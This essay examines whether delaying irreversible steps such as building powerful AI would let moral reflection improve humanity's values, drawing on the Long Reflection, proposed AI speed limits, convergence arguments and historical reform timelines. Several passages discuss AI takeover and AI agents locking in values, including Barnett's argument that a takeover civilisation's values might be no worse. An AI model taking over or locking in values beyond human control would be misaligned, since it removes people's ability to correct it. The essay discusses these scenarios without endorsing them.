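# How Fast Collective Moral Reflection Progresses, and What a Delay Could Achieve

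## The claim that delay buys better values

Some people argue that humanity should postpone irreversible steps, especially building very powerful artificial intelligence (AI). They usually want the time for safety work. Some also argue that societies have been badly wrong about morality before and still disagree about what a good future would contain, and that extra years or decades might let them work out what they value first. This argument depends on values becoming clearer or better with time, and fast enough to matter.

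In this debate, a *delay* is a deliberate postponement of an irreversible step, for months, years, decades or longer. *Moral reflection* means examining one's moral views through argument, evidence and discussion, and being ready to change them. Advocates of delay fear *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can change a set of values or institutions any longer. In the book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which can still take many shapes but may at some point cool and set. He thinks history tends to show "early plasticity, later rigidity". *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, counts this among the book's contentious claims.

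### The argument in steps

Advocates rarely write the argument out in full. Put together from their writings, it runs like this:

1. People will soon face a decision that they cannot reverse.
2. The values they would act on today are probably mistaken, or too unclear to guide them.
3. If they postpone the decision, they will use the time to reflect.
4. Reflection will improve their values.
5. The improved values will govern the decision when it comes.

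The conclusion depends on all five steps. Someone who thinks each step is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all five hold at about 33 percent. That may still be enough to justify waiting if the stakes are high and the downsides of waiting are small.

The case that an irreversible decision is approaching depends on how long software can last. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes MacAskill's argument that people could build AI agents to act on their goals, and that these agents could outlast both their hardware and their makers because anyone can copy software with high fidelity. MacAskill adds that if one group's agents came to dominate the world, no rival value system would be left to replace theirs. Hanson is unconvinced because firms, cities and nations also outlive their members, yet their values often change, and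 because software decays. No past ruler had immortal and perfectly loyal deputies, so this disagreement cannot be settled from the record of past moral change, but the rest of the argument is easier to test against evidence.

The argument that present values are probably mistaken generalises from history. In a 2018 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill cites Aristotle, who was deeply committed to ethics and far ahead of his time on many questions, but still thought slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. The online essay *For A Deep Reflection* adds that if people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they might have taken segregation, and today they would perhaps take factory farming. The history of moral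 and legal change makes it likely that some current view is wrong, but does not show which. Using it as evidence also means judging the past by present views, which are themselves in doubt.

Values can also be too unclear to act on. The same essay gives an example from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its welfare minus some threshold, so a life below the threshold subtracts value. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 0.5 and the threshold is 1, the population's value is plus five billion on the total view and minus five billion on the critical-level view. A civilisation able to create people or digital minds in such numbers would need to know which view to follow.

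Whether people would use a delay to reflect is a separate question, because stopping one activity doesn't oblige anyone to take up another. Past *moratoria* (halts to a specific activity, usually meant to be temporary) are direct evidence of how people use such time. Decades of opinion surveys show how much moral views change when nobody has organised any reflection. Some of that change comes from *cohort replacement*, in which older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Replacement alone can shift a society's average view a long way, even if no adult reconsiders anything.

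*For A Deep Reflection* argues briefly that reflection improves values. If more reflection did not lead to better decisions, people should probably reflect less before big ones, since it would be a strange coincidence if they now reflected exactly the right amount. The argument overlooks the possibility that, over a wide range, more reflection makes decisions neither much better nor much worse. It also concerns decisions in general, whereas the case for delay requires whole societies to improve on moral questions within the time available. Relevant evidence includes historical studies of whether argument caused past reforms, experiments in which citizens deliberate, repeated surveys of professional philosophers, and trials of AI tools. Philosophers also dispute whether even ideal reflection would bring people to agree.

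Finally, the people who have reflected must make the decisions or be able to bind those who do. MacAskill does not expect this to happen by itself. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), he said that a person or small group with total power would be less likely to reflect well, because good reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. The evidence on this condition comes from what governments did with the proposals of citizens' assemblies (bodies of citizens chosen by lot to study a question) and how long laws took to follow opinion.

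### The Long Reflection

The most ambitious form of the idea is the *Long Reflection*. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity, once safe from extinction, should spend a long period working out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible, such as spreading across the stars. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*, describes this as the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or of permanently losing its potential is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential.

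The proposed lengths range from centuries to about a million years. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with far more intelligence and knowledge than people have now. Later in 2018, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, the period was "a million years or something". The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which MichaelA also quotes, gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years". Ord wrote of "centuries (or more)", according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Long reflection*, and MacAskill wrote of "many centuries" in his 2022 book.

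MacAskill reached the 2018 figures by comparing humanity to a person choosing a career. The person should spend a small fraction of their remaining working life on the decision, and humanity may have such a long future that a small fraction of it would be a very long time. On the podcast, MacAskill put the time left on Earth alone at half a billion to a billion years, of which a million years is 0.1 to 0.2 percent. This argument concerns how long humanity could spend on reflection. It includes no estimate of how quickly moral understanding advances, so we can't tell from it whether a century would bring most of the benefit or almost none.

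Asked on the podcast how likely the Long Reflection was, MacAskill declined to give a number but called it "very unlikely", since coordination among many nations and billions of people is rare. Critics add that making humanity safe would itself require irreversible decisions of the kind the Long Reflection is meant to prepare for. In his book, MacAskill concedes a related difficulty he calls the "lock-in paradox", in which a society has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

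Later versions of the proposal are less strict. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill presents the Long Reflection as one version of a broader idea, a halfway stage from which a society can find its way to one of the best possible futures without knowing in advance what that future looks like. Such a society might keep many options open, help people become more able and motivated to reflect, and arrange public deliberation so that better arguments win over time. *For A Deep Reflection* also relaxes the timetable, because once AI can do intellectual work cheaply and in bulk, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than humans alone could in a thousand.

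### The delays proposed for AI

Proposals to slow AI down work on a different timescale. The best-known early one, an open letter of March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "for at least 6 months" (quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's *Alignment*). In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea had made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, but that current models are strong enough, and that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

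The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a speed limit. Under this limit, a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to help build later ones for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day version (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). It also put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

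The delay such a wait causes can differ from the length of the wait, because the wait applies to each new model while research continues with the best model already in use. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Using the AI Futures Project's own model, Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The two results are therefore not independent, but both suggest that the rule would cause a delay of no more than a few months. A century, at the short end of what Ord had in mind,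 is about 400 times as long as a 90-day wait.

The purposes also differ. Amodei wants time so that safety research can keep up with capabilities. The September essay calls more time for public deliberation "surely a good thing", but only as an additional benefit, and it means deliberation about how society uses AI. Lifland wants many years of slowdown, far more than Amodei, because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence.

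Elmore and De Simone, the executive director and organizing director of the campaign group PauseAI US, give moral reflection a larger place in their case. They too begin with the risk of catastrophe, but they argue that solving the alignment problem would not be enough reason to end a pause. They suggest further conditions, including broad consent, for example through a global referendum, and a "moral circle" that has widened to include future generations. They quote Ord on the Long Reflection and ask for such a period before superintelligence.

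Using an AI delay for moral reflection would move the Long Reflection earlier. Ord and MacAskill placed it after humanity had made itself safe, and MacAskill's 2018 version assumed greatly increased intelligence. People reflecting during a delay would still face the danger and would have only the tools available then. The shorter proposals also depend less on the premise that delay improves values than they may seem to. If safety alone justifies six months, any moral learning in those months is a bonus. The premise is needed only to justify a delay longer than safety requires.

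### What "progress" could mean

*Moral change* is any lasting shift in a society's moral views or laws. *Moral progress* is moral change for the better, by a standard the speaker has to state. People who say that time brings progress may mean any of five things, four of which researchers can measure without deciding which morality is true.

**Views change.** Researchers measure this by asking the same question in different years and comparing the answers. It is the easiest sense of progress to measure and also the weakest, since views can change in any direction and for any reason.

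*Convergence* is a fall in the differences between the moral views of people or societies. Views can change without converging. If a share *p* of a population accepts a practice and the rest reject it, the chance that two people picked at random disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That chance is 18 percent when 10 percent of people accept the practice, 50 percent when half do, and 18 percent again when 90 percent do. A reform that gradually gains acceptance across a society therefore increases disagreement before reducing it, and a survey taken halfway would show divergence. Convergence also doesn't prove moral insight, because values can spread in other ways. MacAskill names conquest as the most dramatic way one set of values could spread across the world.

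The claim assumes that changes in people's values last. People who discuss a question for a weekend may give new answers on Sunday and their old ones a year later. To test whether changes last, researchers have to question the same people again later or follow a whole society long enough to see reversals.

**Laws or decisions follow.** Opinion can shift for decades while the law stays the same, and legislators sometimes change the law before opinion shifts. This may be the sense that matters most for the argument about delay, because a better view helps only if it affects the decision.

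The remaining sense is that the new views are *better*, which no survey can measure. A survey records what people believe, but a researcher needs a standard from outside the answers to judge whether a change in belief is an improvement. If the standard is the later respondents' own views, every change counts as an improvement, because they would have approved of the opposite change just as readily had it happened. Asking people whether their society has become more moral only collects another opinion. A researcher who applies a personal moral view assumes an answer to the question that the delay was meant to give people time to consider.

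Researchers can examine how a change in moral views came about by checking whether people changed their minds after learning relevant facts, whether their views became more consistent, and whether the new views survived good objections. MacAskill holds that reason, reflection and empathy are the most important means of improving moral views, and that faster growth or a higher birth rate does not make a society morally superior. But a good process is evidence of a better result only to someone who already trusts the process, and it does not guarantee one. Aristotle, for example, reasoned carefully about ethics and still defended slavery.

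## Arguments over whether reflection would converge

A delay could clarify everyone's values and still leave people divided when it ended. Philosophers disagree about whether careful reflection would bring different views together. The most detailed case against expecting this is in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought. MacAskill is also one of the two people who proposed the Long Reflection.

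### What would have to converge

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would, in reasonably good conditions, reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They call this outcome *WAM-convergence*, for widespread, accurate and motivational. A society could fall short of it by agreeing on a mistaken view, or by finding the right one and not acting on it.

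The relevant motivation is a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. Someone with this motivation might help the poor because that seems best, but would change course on learning that something else was better. Moral arguments are unlikely to redirect someone who is attached to helping the poor as a particular cause.

The standard of accuracy is also high. The essay belongs to the same series as *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), which defines a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse think few possible futures qualify. That alone doesn't make failure likely, since very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet engineers found some because they were trying to. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives,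 at 5 to 10 percent of what it might be, up from below 1 percent in his 2022 book.

### Present agreement and past progress

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. The Forethought essay gives this agreement little weight, because such goods are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasant experience matters, and someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want both favour physical health. But with far more powerful technology, the hedonist might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the other might think worse than an ordinary life.

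People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it's poor evidence of where free reflection would have led. Groups that agree on many priorities can also disagree on later ones. Two groups might both want to cure the easy diseases and then end extreme poverty, but find much further down their lists of priorities that one group's ideal future rules out the other's.

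These points cast the most doubt on agreement about distant futures that people can shape very precisely, and less on agreement about nearer decisions. People who would design different utopias can still agree that an experiment is too dangerous to run, though they may not agree on what a superintelligent AI should ultimately aim for.

Past moral change is the other common reason for optimism. Many societies have turned against slavery and towards democracy, and liberal values seem to have spread as countries grew richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people are judging this trend by the values it gave them, and they suggest explanations that don't involve moral insight. The trend may have been a historical accident that would have gone differently if the industrial revolution had happened in China. Liberal values may suit post-industrial economies, or globalisation may have rewarded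 countries for conforming.

They argue that, under any of these explanations, we should not expect the trend to continue once AI has made human labour economically worthless. But a delay would postpone that point, and if post-industrial life favours liberal values, it would presumably keep favouring them in the meantime. That gives anyone who likes the trend a reason to wait, but it would not show that the trend leads to the truth.

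The record also looks less like steady progress from some moral standpoints. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of welfare, might count the move to smaller families as an enormous loss. If US fertility had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Past reforms often depended on wronged people protesting and organising on their own behalf. Chickens and people who don't yet exist cannot do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

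### Reflection as a random walk

The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres will be near each other whichever directions they take, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will put them far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people have done very little moral reflection so far, so the similarity of their present views is little evidence of whether they would agree after much more.

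A note in MacAskill's series models this by treating each view as a point on a plane. All views start at the same place and move at random, independently of one another, so the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. In the walking comparison, people who keep to different straight lines move apart faster, in proportion to the distance walked.

Suppose two views start at the same point and each takes one step of length 1 in a random direction every year. If the steps are independent, the average squared distances add up, so after *n* years each view is typically (in root-mean-square terms) √*n* from its starting point, and the two views are typically √(2*n*) apart. The gap is 7.1 after 25 years and 14.1 after 100, so it doubles when the time quadruples.

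A pull towards a common point can reverse the result. Suppose each year every view first moves a tenth of the way towards that point and then takes its random step. The pull multiplies the gap between two views by 0.9, and so the squared gap by 0.81. The two random steps then add 2 to the squared gap on average. The average squared gap therefore settles at 2/0.19, or about 10.5, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.2. The table compares views that start together with views that start 20 apart.

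| Years | Start together, no pull | Start together, 10% pull | Start 20 apart, no pull | Start 20 apart, 10% pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 20.2 | 13.3 |
| 25 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 3.2 | 24.5 | 3.2 |

If something pulls views together, those that start far apart will move closer, but those that start together will still drift apart, up to a limit. Whether reflection brings people closer therefore depends on how far apart they are now as well as on whether anything draws them together. The essay pictures everyone starting reflection from the same spot, but it also says that people are nowhere near full agreement today.

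The gap also depends on how independent the steps are. People who reflect together hear many of the same arguments, so their steps may be correlated. If two people's steps had a correlation of 0.9, the gap after a century without any pull would be 4.5 instead of 14.1. A society that argues in public might therefore drift apart much more slowly than one whose members reflect alone.

The pull could come from social pressure rather than moral truth, and two points of attraction would split people into two camps. Nobody has measured the length of a step or the strength of a pull, so the model shows what convergence would require but not how likely it is. MacAskill cites a study as a reason to doubt that values are currently converging. It found that the gap in values between Western countries and the rest of the world widened over 40 years, though he has not vetted it.

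### With and without moral facts

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this would make convergence more likely, but they doubt it would be enough, because the true morality might seem alien to most people. Internalists about moral judgement hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people might avoid learning moral truths that would require large sacrifices. Externalists deny this link, so on their view people could accept the truth and feel no urge to act on it. Many people already believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

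If there are no objective moral facts, the difficulty is getting people to agree. The essay concentrates on subjectivism. In its simplest form, this view holds that one outcome is better than another, for a given person, if that person prefers it, and people's preferences differ. A more refined subjectivist appeals to what people would prefer after ideal reflection, but must then explain what makes reflection ideal. Anyone who doubts objective moral truth has little reason to accept an objectively correct way of reflecting. If each person instead reflects in the way they now favour, they must choose how much weight to give their intuitions relative to simpler theories, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views. Different choices could lead to different conclusions even if nobody makes a mistake.

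Two people who became classical utilitarians might still want different futures, because they could disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it and what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. Some early readers of the essay replied that, after reflection, they would also want other people to get what those people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this prediction to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

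This is a good argument against the hope that everyone will settle on a single best future. It depends heavily on the premise that small moral differences destroy most of the future's value. The two utilitarians might disagree about what to do with a galaxy and still vote the same way on every question before their parliament.

People might also decline to follow their own reflection. The essay asks readers to imagine they suspect that countless years of thought would leave them unable to justify buying their partner a birthday present when strangers needed the money more. Most would probably buy the present anyway. Better advisers might not help, because people can choose ones who share their outlook, as politicians do. Billionaires' giving offers a little evidence about motivation. The essay estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what their wealth would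 earn at a 5 percent return, so having far more than they need has not made most of them devote their income to others.

Convergence also requires that people be able to act on what they have learned. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the obstacles *blockers*. Extinction is the clearest example, and an early lock-in could prevent later generations from reaching a great future even if they all wanted one. Competition might produce a future that nobody chose, or false beliefs about the world might spread because they are catchier than true ones. A delay would help with blockers that people can remove before it ends, but it would also give harmful beliefs more time to spread.

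Values can spread without anyone changing their mind. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, so their wealth might grow faster than other people's. Suppose they own 1 percent of all wealth and their holdings grow 1 percent a year faster than everyone else's. Their share would be only 2.7 percent after a century, but over 99 percent after a thousand years. This process is too slow to matter during any delay now proposed for AI, and it would favor patient people's values whether or not those values are right.

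### The case for modest optimism

Optimists about convergence begin with the disagreements that rest on mistakes. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different effects on society, and better evidence could settle that. Others share principles but reason badly from them, and would see the error once someone pointed it out. The Forethought essay accepts that disagreement of this kind could shrink. The remaining dispute is over how much moral disagreement rests on such mistakes.

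Suppose 60 of every 100 moral disputes rest on such mistakes, and each decade of reflection resolves half of the remaining disputes of this kind. Then 70 disputes would be left after ten years, 55 after twenty and never fewer than 40. The first decades would bring most of the benefit, which favours a moderate delay over one of many centuries. Better information can also create disagreement. If two people both oppose euthanasia, one on principle and the other out of a mistaken fear of abuse, correcting the mistake might divide them.

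The optimists' other argument is that a delay can be worthwhile without convergence. *For A Deep Reflection* compares moral decisions with trying to make the universe as beautiful as possible. People can believe that careful thought would help with that without believing that beauty is objective. On this view, reflection only has to make the eventual decision better on average. It might do so by ruling out a few terrible options, even if people still disagreed about the best one.

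The two sides are partly answering different questions. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would bring nearly everyone to one accurate view, but a delay could be worthwhile without that agreement if it improved the decision by enough to outweigh the downsides of waiting. MacAskill sees no conflict between these positions, and the same series lists slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, among the ways to keep humanity's options open.

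The claim that thinking helps on average also has a weakness. A reader commenting on the essay objects that each step of reasoning may be wrong, so a long chain becomes less reliable as it grows if nobody checks it against experience. The reader adds that humanity might die out while it reflects, and would prefer to reflect and expand into space at the same time. Replying that thinking is better than not thinking doesn't answer the objection, because people who keep acting also keep thinking, and they learn from what happens.

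### Trade instead of agreement

People who never agree may still be able to make a deal. In *moral trade*, a term the Forethought essay takes from Ord, people with different values exchange concessions so that each thinks the world has improved. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer dropping litter.

The gains from trade could be very large where people want different things. Suppose two groups each own half of 100 star systems. One cares only about the nearest system, and the other values all of them equally. If they split every system evenly, each group gets half of what it wants. If the first group instead takes the nearest system and gives up the rest, it gets everything it wants and the second gets 99 percent of what it wants. Groups can also share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who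 value mainly wisdom might build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

Trade works less well between groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two believers who want the universe devoted to different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade also does not help a moral view that nobody with bargaining power holds, so a concentration of power could remove the benefit of trade altogether.

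Threats are a further danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources. A note in MacAskill's series considers a future in which people spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If good and bad outcomes count equally, this lowers the future's value by only two percentage points. If bad outcomes count 100 times as much, the harm outweighs all the good that the other 99 percent can do.

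A delay could give people time to set up institutions that enforce bargains and prevent threats, which may be easier than settling moral philosophy. But waiting can also make a bargain harder to reach. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, many people might now be content with goods they soon have enough of. Once very rich, they might want ever more of something else, and a deal would satisfy fewer of them.

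### Objections to a long halt

Critics of the Long Reflection often accept that thinking is useful but object to what a halt would involve. Hanson argues that many small choices, made by people who influence one another, add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He thinks preventing such changes for centuries would take something close to a world government. People might grow used to a static world, and if ending the halt required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) similarly doubts that humanity could sustain 10,000 years of reflection without harming people. He expects that only authoritarian institutions could stop individuals and groups from acting in their own interest.

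Defenders reply that a halt could still allow most change. Ord proposed only the binding international rules needed to prevent a few countries from endangering everyone. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, he has since said that the Long Reflection was never meant as an exact plan. Others would allow changes that are very hard to undo and forbid only those that are irreversible in principle. Hanson answers that this distinction is unclear, since with enough money and coordination people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. His objection is strong against a general halt lasting centuries but weaker against a delay of a few years to one technology, although someone would have to enforce that too.

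Stocker also doubts that people can work out their values in isolation from trade and practical work, which show them when they are wrong. A society cut off from such tests might come to reward ideas that are merely fashionable. MacAskill's 2022 book partly anticipates this objection by proposing that different societies try different ways of living and that people move freely between them, so that migration gives some evidence of which societies are better. An AI delay would interrupt ordinary life much less than the Long Reflection would, because people would go on working, voting and having children.

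The computer engineer Wei Dai once thought that humanity could spend centuries on moral philosophy if it managed to coordinate. He now suspects that values often change through unstable social dynamics, in which people compete to display whatever virtue is in favour. His father, who lived through China's Cultural Revolution, told him to watch for another. Dai worries that a society caught up in such a movement might abandon the delay and rush to build an AI that locked in its values, even at a greater risk of disaster.

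The usual reply is that such episodes pass and longer trends, such as the rejection of slavery, resume. That offers little reassurance if a single episode is enough to cause a lock-in. If the chance of such an episode were 5 percent per decade, it would be about 1 percent over two years and 40 percent over a century. But ending the delay now carries the same kind of risk, because it would lock in the values that prevail today. Dai's objection therefore favours waiting only while the present seems worse than an average later moment. Dai still thought a long delay might be worth pursuing, because he was even more pessimistic about the direct routes to safe AI.

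Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, questions whether later human values would be better than the alternatives. An AI takeover, unlike an asteroid strike, would leave a civilisation behind, and he finds little evidence that its values would be worse, from an impartial point of view, than those of future humans. Human generations also die and leave the world to successors who think differently. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* concludes that a long delay for the sake of alignment looks clearly beneficial from only one of the moral perspectives it considers.

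Critics of Barnett reply that future humans will share genes and culture with people alive now, so their values will probably be closer to ours than an AI's would be. He answers that AI systems will also be shaped by human data and training. The critics' reply is a weak defence of moral reflection too, because if present values are probably mistaken, similarity to them is little reason to favour future humans. Defenders would have to show that humans are better placed than AI systems to correct the mistakes, or that it is wise to keep the choice open while nobody knows whether they are.

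Barnett also objects that a delay would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. In one of his calculations, a ten-year pause lowers the risk that AI destroys humanity by 1 percentage point, from 2 percent to 1 percent. If AI-driven medicine would otherwise have prevented every death in those years, the pause would lead to about 680 million deaths, or 8.3 percent of the people now alive. The assumption about medicine is extreme, and anyone who counts future generations would accept many more deaths for the same reduction in risk. Still, the calculation does show that keeping the choice open could mean losing lives.

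In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill find convergence among humans alone less plausible than either no convergence or a broad convergence that includes AI systems. Convergence among humans alone would be a strong reason to let humans reflect first, so their view makes it harder to defend human reflection as special. If convergence were broad, a delay might be best spent on making AI systems able to reflect well. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further and would give such systems most high-stakes decisions once people had aligned and tested them.

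## How long past moral and legal changes took

For many past reforms, we know roughly when people began arguing publicly for the change, when they organised, when the first country changed its law, and when most others followed. The gaps between those dates give some idea of how much a society's values can improve in five years or in a hundred.

### British abolition

A few Quakers in Pennsylvania objected to slavery in 1688, and the Philadelphia teacher Anthony Benezet published the first of many pamphlets against it in 1759. On 22 May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to end the British slave trade. They left slavery itself for later because they thought the trade would be easier to end.

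The campaign moved fast at first. In 1788 supporters sent Parliament about a hundred petitions, and Parliament limited the number of captives a ship could carry. In 1791 the House of Commons voted 163 to 88 against William Wilberforce's first attempt to introduce an abolition bill. A year later Parliament received 519 petitions with some 390,000 signatures, and the Commons voted 230 to 85 to end the slave trade gradually. The House of Lords never passed the measure, so British slave ships were still sailing five years after the campaign's founding meeting.

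The British campaign to abolish the slave trade stalled after war with revolutionary France began in 1793. An abolition bill failed by four votes in 1796, and later bills also failed. In 1807 the Commons approved abolition of the trade by 283 votes to 16. Even in 1805, an observer would have had little reason to expect such a large majority.

Slavery continued in the colonies. Campaigners founded a new national society in 1823 to end slavery gradually, but by the early 1830s many of them wanted to end it at once. Enslaved people in Jamaica revolted at the end of 1831. In 1833 Parliament passed an act to free about 800,000 enslaved people and paid their owners £20 million in compensation. The enslaved people received nothing, and most of them had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" from August 1834 until that system ended in August 1838. The act also left out the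 territories of the East India Company, and in the British protectorate of Sierra Leone slavery stayed legal until 1928.

Measured from the meeting in London, British abolition took 20 years if it ended with the ban on the trade, 46 if it ended with the act of 1833, 51 if it ended with the freeing of the last apprentices, and 141 if it ended with abolition in Sierra Leone. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, Mauritania was the last country to ban slavery, in 1981, 194 years after the London meeting. Mauritania did not make it possible to prosecute slaveholders until 2007.

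The abolition of slavery may not be permanent. Afghanistan banned slavery in 1923, but in January 2026 the Taliban, who rule the country, issued a criminal code for their courts that "expressly recognizes slavery", according to Amnesty International's *The Taliban must immediately revoke the Criminal Procedure Regulation of the Courts* (2026). ReliefWeb's *COI Query* is more cautious. It notes that one article makes the type of punishment depend on whether the offender is free or a slave, but it attributes the view that the code indirectly authorises slavery only to "some sources".

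A legal ban also does not necessarily end the practice. Our World in Data's *Tracking historical progress against slavery and forced labor* (2026) tries to date when large-scale forced labour ended, using ratings by country experts for the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg. It counts a country as having large-scale forced labour if the practice was widespread and the state accepted it, or if it was substantial and the state could not or would not contain it. By this standard, 165 of 174 present-day countries had large-scale forced labour in 1789, almost 100 at the end of the Second World War, 31 in 1975 and nine in 2024.

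### Six changes compared

The next table compares the abolition of slavery with five other changes. It leaves out early laws that governments soon reversed, such as the French decree of 1794 and Tuscany's abolition of the death penalty from 1786 to 1790.

| Change | First sustained argument | First organised campaign | First lasting national law | Half of countries | Latest or remaining holdouts |
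|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of slavery | 1759 | 1787, Britain | 1805, Haiti | About 1950, in practice | Mauritania, 1981 |
| Votes for women | 1790 | 1848, United States | 1893, New Zealand | By 1960 | Saudi Arabia, 2015 |
| End of the death penalty | 1764 | 1845, United States | 1863, Venezuela | 2015 | 17 countries executed people in 2025 |
| Legal same-sex acts | 1864 | 1897, Germany | 1791, France | 1990s | 65 UN members still criminalise them |
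| Same-sex marriage | 1970 | About 1985, Netherlands | 2001, Netherlands | Not reached (38 countries) | About 155 countries |
| Limits on factory farming | 1964 | 1967, Britain | 1981, Switzerland | Not reached | Most countries |

The halfway date for slavery, about 1950, is an estimate of when the number of countries with large-scale forced labour fell to 87, half of 174. It assumes that the number fell evenly between 1945 and 1975. Haiti's constitution of 1805 came out of a revolution by enslaved people, so its early date is little evidence of what the campaign in London achieved.

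Hill and Sevilla's short study of how moral philosophy contributed to reform lists a burst of writing on women's suffrage that began with the French philosopher Condorcet's 1790 essay on admitting women to citizenship. In 1848, the convention at Seneca Falls, New York, called for women to have the vote. According to Our World in Data, New Zealand was the first country where women gained a universal right to vote. Pew Research Center found that 129 of 198 countries and territories gave women the vote between 1893 and 1960, so half had done so before 1960. Switzerland did not do so until 1971. Verdict lists Saudi Arabia last, in 2015, when women there first voted in municipal elections.

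The Italian writer Cesare Beccaria made the best-known early case against the death penalty in 1764, and American opponents formed a national society in 1845. Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026) counts 16 countries that had abolished the death penalty for all crimes in 1977 and 113 at the end of 2025. The count passed 100, more than half of all countries, in 2015. In August 2026 the Lebanese parliament voted for abolition. Bedard (2026), in *Lebanon Parliament Abolishes Death Penalty After 22-Year-Long Unofficial Moratorium*, reports that Lebanon will be the 114th country on Amnesty's count. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Lebanon abolishes the death penalty after 22 years without an execution* counts it as the 129th, presumably because it defines abolition more loosely.

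Legal change on homosexuality began before any organised campaign for it, the reverse of the usual order. France dropped sodomy from its penal code in 1791, along with other "imaginary crimes", more than seventy years before the German lawyer Karl Heinrich Ulrichs began to publish pamphlets in defence of men who loved men. The first organisation to campaign for repeal, the Scientific-Humanitarian Committee, met in Berlin in 1897. Mignot, in *Decriminalization of homosexuality since the 18th century*, finds that the share of countries that did not criminalise same-sex acts rose from 35 percent in 1950 to 66 percent in 2020. *Global legal environment for LGBTQ sexuality and public health* reports that most countries still criminalised them in the 1980s and that change sped up in the 1990s, so the share probably passed half in that decade.

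A same-sex couple in Minnesota applied for a marriage licence in 1970 and went to court when officials refused it. Dutch activists began pressing their government for same-sex marriage in the mid-1980s. The first same-sex marriages with full national recognition took place in Amsterdam on 1 April 2001, according to Pew Research Center. By June 2026, another 37 countries had legalised same-sex marriage, according to GZERO Media (2026).

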